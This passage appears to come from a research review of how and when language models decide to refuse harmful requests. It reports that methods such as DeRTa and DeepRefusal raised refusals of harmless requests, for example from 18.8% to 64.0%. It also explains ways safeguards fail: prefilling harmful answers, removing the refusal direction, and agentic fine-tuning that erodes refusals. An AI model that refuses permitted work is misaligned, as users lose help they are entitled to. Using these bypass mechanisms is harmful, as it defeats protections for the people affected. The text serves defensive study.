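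A model can still lose its decision to refuse at the answer boundary. Yin and colleagues used a probe trained to predict refusal and tracked its score through the reasoning of several models. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones during the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few template tokens before the answer, a drop they call a refusal cliff. Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3 showed little or no fall, and their scores sometimes rose. The results for these two models are compatible with the jump that Weng and colleagues measured in Qwen3, but other reasoning models may not follow the same pattern.

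In a small study of a medical model, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting a problem and refusing. The paper puts the model's processing into words, token by token, as the model reads a request and as it answers. Safety concerns appeared during reading in 11 of 14 requests that the model went on to refuse and in none of 20 harmless ones. Refusal language appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14, but in all 14 once the model was answering. In six other unsafe cases, the same safety concerns appeared but no refusal formed, and the model complied.

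### When the reasoning settles the outcome

To find out when the decision to refuse happens, researchers can let a model continue from different points in the text and measure how often it refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) did this with four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. Three learned to reason by imitating a larger model (distillation). The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning and was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies.

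They first tested whether the reasoning affects the outcome at all. For each of 1,946 prompts, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers to each chain. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. With $\mathbf{s}_{ij}$ for the scores on prompt $i$ after chain $j$, $\mathbf{s}_i$ for all the scores on that prompt and $k_i$ for its number of chains, they compared the standard deviations

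$$\sigma[\mathbf{s}_i] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j} \sigma[\mathbf{s}_{ij}].$$

If one chain always leads to refusal and another always to compliance, the first value is 0.5 and the second is 0. If the model had already decided before it started reasoning, the chain would not matter and the two values would be about equal. In all four models, fixing the chain reduced the variation for many prompts. For GPT-OSS-20B the average fell to 0.003, so the answer almost always followed from the reasoning. Many other prompts led to refusal every time, particularly in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The model may have decided on those before it began to reason, or reached the same decision in every chain.

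Yamaguchi and colleagues next looked for where the outcome became fixed. They kept the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on, and let the model finish ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation dropped sharply near the beginning, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined more gradually over the whole chain.

Very small differences in that first sentence could matter. For one harmful request, the team compared five slightly different restatements as openings, with 15 continuations of each. The average score was 0.00 after one opening and 0.98 after another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate the same larger model, scored 0.13 and 1.00 after the same two sentences. Because the researchers supplied the opening sentence, the result shows that it influenced the outcome and did not just reflect a decision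 the model had already made.

These results describe selected cases, because the sentence-by-sentence experiment used 32 prompts per model, sampled from those whose outcome varied greatly between reasoning chains but hardly at all within one. The two models differ in size as well as training, so distillation may not explain the contrast between them. In the distilled model, though, the first sentence of the reasoning can determine whether it refuses, and the refusal appears only after the rest of the chain. The text in between carries the decision forward, as Yang and colleagues also found for this model in *Beyond a Single Direction*.

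### One addition or many

Kompella and Mahajan argue from their experiments on Sarvam-30B that refusal builds up during generation. They first took the model's harm direction, which is the average difference between its states on harmful and harmless prompts, and added it once, at layer 10 (the layers are numbered 0 to 18). They then used the logit lens to track the log-probability of a refusal token through the later layers.

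| Layer | Without the addition | With the addition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

The values are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a gain of 1.70 makes the token about 5.5 times as likely. That gain had mostly disappeared by layer 14, and at the output the token was slightly less likely than before. Adding the direction at several layers in the same pass did not help, because the effect never reached layers 15 to 18.

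They then added the direction at layer 10 again for every token the model generated. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random vector of the same length produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. In a separate sweep over layers, the effect depended strongly on depth.

| Layer of the repeated addition | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
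|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests newly refused | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

The result for layer 10 was 80% in the sweep but 65% in the main experiment at the same strength, so small differences in the sweep mean little. The fall after layer 10 is much larger than this 15-point gap. It suggests that the layers around 11 and 12 read the harm signal, and that an addition above them comes too late in each pass. This resembles Arditi's finding in Qwen 1.8B that most of the important reading happens in a narrow range of middle layers.

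Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model does not read off refusal in a single pass. The repeated additions clearly work, but the comparison with the single addition is less convincing because the two experiments measured different things. The researchers looked at the next token after the single addition and at the finished reply after the repeated ones. At a log-probability of −38, a refusal word had practically no chance of coming next with or without the added vector, probably because Sarvam-30B reasons before it answers and no refusal word was due at that point. A single addition might have changed the first words of the reasoning, and through them the final answer, without making "sorry" any more likely as the next token. Letting the model write a full reply after one addition would test this. The repeated version also applies far more of the vector in total, spread over every token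 of the reasoning and the answer.

Models that reply without reasoning first provide some evidence for the opposite view. In Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the attention swaps by Weng and colleagues changed only the position just before the reply, but this change to a single pass was enough to produce many full refusals of harmless requests. The first word of a refusal in such a model seems to result from a single pass, and later passes continue from that word.

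A gradual build-up is more plausible in reasoning models, because one forward pass can influence the final answer only through the text that follows and the states stored along the way. How gradual it is seems to vary, since a single sentence could settle the outcome in the distilled Llama model. Kompella and Mahajan limit their claim to Sarvam-30B. They looked for the same late components in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it does not reason before answering, so they could not use it to test the claim about generation. They did not repeat the experiment in another reasoning model.

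## Why training concentrates refusal in the opening tokens

Chat models that answer without reasoning first usually commit to a refusal within a few tokens, partly because of how developers train them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a base model's predictions mainly at the first few positions of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. If they are right, the base model could already write most of what follows "I cannot".

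### Comparing a chat model with its base model

Qi and colleagues gave a chat model and its base model the same prompt $x$ and the same fixed reply $y$, and compared their predictions at each position $k$. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

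The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If "I" and "Sure" are the only candidates for the first token, and the chat model gives "I" a probability of 98% while the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. If, further into the reply, the chat model gives a refusal word 2% and the base model gives it 1%, the divergence is about 0.004.

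The fixed replies were harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, so the chat models had to predict text they would almost never write. In the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

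KL divergence also picks up differences that have nothing to do with refusal. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to assess a request before answering, and their divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reply. Divergence also stays high for a version that the study labels unaligned, because only the base model starts answering immediately. High divergence late in a reply is therefore weak evidence of safety by itself. It is stronger evidence in *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models on safety, because the divergence there stayed high on safety prompts and low on general ones.

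*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a narrower measure, which tracks how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, this suppression averaged 3.3 after a standard method that trains on preferred and rejected replies, and 9.0 after the study's own method. Standard training still has some effect deep into a reply, so its shallowness is a matter of degree.

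### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Qi and colleagues also supplied the first words of a reply and let the base models continue. The table shows how often the result was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
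| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These models had no safety training, yet a five-word opening prevented nearly all harmful replies. This is probably because people who start to refuse usually go on refusing, and base models learn this pattern from ordinary text. The chat versions rely heavily on such openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

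Safety training must also make the model more likely to finish a refusal it has started. The Llama base model still gave harmful replies 16.4% of the time after "I cannot", whereas the chat models gave none after any of the openings.

### Why later tokens get little correction

In supervised training on example refusals, the loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The gradient of this loss with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$. If the base model assigns "I" a probability of 5% at the start of a reply, training pushes its logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.95. If the model already assigns "request" a probability of 98% after "I cannot fulfill your", the magnitude is only 0.02.

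Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives every next token of a training reply a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. At the start of training, the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities with respect to its parameters $\theta$ then satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \rVert < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon} \qquad \text{for } t > t_c,$$

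where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. They prove that over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps, the predictions at these later positions stay close to those of the base model.

Real models only roughly meet the assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful reply. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. At 0.5, training still pushes half as hard as it can. Much of that push probably affects the refusal's wording, since a refusal can be finished in many ways.

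Another cause, according to Qi and colleagues, is that training rarely covers cases where a late refusal would be useful. People do not naturally write examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for how it would continue one.

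Training that explicitly penalizes harmful replies can also take a shortcut. For a harmful reply $h$ with first token $h_1$, Qi and colleagues give the extreme case

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0.$$

The model can never write this reply on its own, although it would be certain to finish it after the first token.

### Restoring and protecting the opening

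Later training can weaken refusal openings. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on harmless examples of web browsing and coding, to turn them into agents that carry out tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became much better at web tasks, but it refused only 8% of harmful web tasks, down from 32%, and 3% of harmful coding tasks, down from 15%. Before fine-tuning, all its refusals of web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals of coding tasks began with "I can't". Afterwards, its first tokens were heavily skewed towards words that start carrying out the task.

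Refusals of harmful coding tasks fell in all five models tested. On web tasks, two of the three models refused slightly more often than before but also completed more of the harmful tasks.

The researchers then made the fine-tuned Llama agent start every reply with "I can't". The rates without this opening differ somewhat from those in the main experiment.

| Measure | No opening supplied | "I can't" supplied |
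|---|---|---|
| Harmful web tasks refused | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful coding tasks refused | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Harmless web tasks completed | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| Harmless coding tasks completed | 84.3% | 46.8% |

The two-word opening restored refusal completely on web tasks but only slightly on coding tasks. It also roughly halved success on harmless tasks, so it can start a refusal even when the request is harmless.

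Hahm and colleagues used an automated search for reply openings that made a web agent refuse harmful tasks without disrupting harmless ones. With the best opening, the agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks. When the same search optimized text for the end of the user's prompt instead, the agent refused only 14.3%. The start of the reply seems to be an unusually effective place to influence refusal.

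A linear probe suggests that the agents still represent harmful tasks as harmful when they fail to refuse them. The probe's average reading over the words of a harmful task indicated harm even in agents that went on to carry out the task, but its reading at the last token before the reply was low. Supplying the optimized opening raised the reading at that token. The researchers trained the probe on chat requests, so it may be less accurate for web tasks.

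If refusal depends on the opening, protecting only the opening during later training should preserve refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary tasks with a penalty that kept its predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. Training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4% without the penalty but only to 3.2% with it, and the summaries were almost as good. The penalty was less worthwhile on mathematical word problems, where it lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% and the rate of harmful replies rose only to 3.3% without it.

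### Training models to refuse later

Dependence on the opening is also a weakness, because a model that starts its response without refusing can go on to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Several groups have therefore trained models to refuse at later positions too.

Qi and colleagues wrote what they call safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that starts abruptly after them. In half of the cases $k$ is 0, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

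$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is a harmless instruction and $y'$ the original model's reply to it. The second term discourages changes to ordinary behaviour.

This training used only 256 harmful requests, and it raised the divergence from the base model at later token positions. The model continued a harmful answer that was already under way in 3 to 5% of cases, down from 42 to 57%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

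The small number of examples also helps explain why refusal is shallow. It fits better with the argument based on $p - 1$, because the model gives a very low probability to a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, so training on one produces a large gradient. Bach and colleagues argue instead that later positions inherently get weaker training signals, partly because early tokens influence every prediction after them. If that were the main obstacle, a few hundred examples would probably not be enough.

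Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, started from a similar observation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced refusal words in 480 replies to a set of adversarial prompts, and in 478 of them the words came within the first five tokens. Their method, DeRTa, combines two kinds of training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{"sorry"} \mid x, h_{<t}).$$

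The first term resembles recovery training. The second trains the model to say "sorry" at every position of a harmful answer, so a 200-token answer gives the model 200 chances to learn to switch to a refusal. Training never rewards the model for predicting the harmful text.

Across six kinds of adversarial prompts, Llama-3-70B's average rate of harmful replies was 70.6% with standard safety training and 8.8% with DeRTa. Scores on mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness barely changed. In versions trained with the second term, 22.3% of the safe replies contained a refusal word after the 30th token.

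The main drawback was that the model's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 such questions to the training data brought that rate down to 18.0%, but the rate of harmful replies rose to 13.2%. The test questions came from the same collection as the added ones, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which combines recovery examples with changes inside the network. It trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is missing from randomly chosen layers and positions. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful replies in two tests.

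| Further training | Harmful answer already under way | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Recovery examples only | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Random removal only | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Recovery examples taught the model to refuse later in a reply but barely reduced its dependence on the refusal direction. Randomly removing the direction taught the model to refuse without it, but almost only from the start of a reply. Random removal worked less well in Llama-2-7B, which even after the full training still gave harmful replies in 36.9% of cases without the direction.

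DeepRefusal lowered Llama-3's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 75.4% to 72.4% and its score on a conversation test from 6.89 to 5.94. Ordinary refusal training caused a larger drop in mathematics and a smaller one in conversation. The model also refused more harmless requests as random removal increased, from 20% with no removal to 28.5% at the chosen probability of one half and 49.5% when removal was constant.

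### Early in the text or early in the writing?

A model that writes from left to right produces the opening words of a reply first, but a diffusion language model may not. It starts with a reply made entirely of masked positions, predicts all of them at once, and fixes a few tokens at each of many denoising steps, so a word near the end can be among the first it fixes.

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream. When the models refused, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction in the first 8% of steps and near the start of the text. To separate the effect of timing from that of position, the researchers placed a short refusal at different points in the reply before denoising began, so that it was always early in the writing process but not always early in the text. The table shows the rate of harmful replies from the base models.

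| Where the refusal starts | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal supplied | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| 1% of the way through | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 12.5% | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

A refusal's position in the text matters even when the refusal is present from the first denoising step. In LLaDA, though, a refusal placed three quarters of the way through the text still halved the rate of harmful replies. Diffusion models like LLaDA can use later words when they fill in earlier ones, so a late refusal can change the text before it.

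Wang and colleagues then varied the step at which they intervened. At the chosen step, they fixed "sorry" or "can't" in place if it was the top prediction at any masked position. In the base models, intervening at the earliest steps lowered the rate of harmful replies most, and the benefit faded after step 8. But later steps have fewer masked positions and probably fewer chances to intervene, so timing may matter less than it appears.

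They also looked for refusal words among the top predictions during denoising. Such words appeared at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, but the model kept them in only 4.1%. They appeared in all of the safe replies, and the model kept them in 98%. The 98% figure for unsafe replies may be inflated, because the automatically selected word lists include some fairly ordinary words, such as "really" and "information" for Dream. A decoding rule that fixed persistent refusal words early lowered LLaDA's rate of harmful replies on one benchmark only modestly, from 28.8% to 23.3%.

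These results support a broader version of the shallow-alignment account, in which refusal depends on what the model commits to early, and the opening words also have their own effect.

### Where the pressure falls and which blocks respond

The account explains which positions in a reply training changes most, but it says little about which parts of the network change. Let $c_b$ be the output of block $b$ at the position that produces the first token, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. If we hold the normalization scale $\rho$ fixed and include its gains in the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the direct part of the gradient is

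$$\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c_b}\right|_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{\rho}\, W_U^{\top}(p - e_y).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every block, so training pushes all blocks directly towards "I" with equal strength. Earlier blocks also receive gradients through the later ones. Weng and colleagues measured an increase in late MLP writing after post-training, which is compatible with this, but an increase in late attention writing would be too.

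The DeepRefusal results show that the position of a refusal is weak evidence about its mechanism. Two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about equally well in the middle of a harmful answer, but one depended heavily on the refusal direction and the other hardly at all.

It is also unclear why ordinary chat models rarely refuse late in a reply. They might stop detecting the harm, or they might detect it without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports the second explanation. When the researchers inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, the states at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation was clearer in longer replies. The states at the model's own generated tokens gave a much weaker signal. Weng and colleagues similarly found a stronger harm signal at the answer boundary than inside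 the reasoning.

Models with recovery training can begin a refusal far from the usual template tokens, so they can be used to study the missing step. Swapping block outputs where the refusal begins would show whether the late MLPs that help produce "I" at the start of a reply also produce it in the middle.
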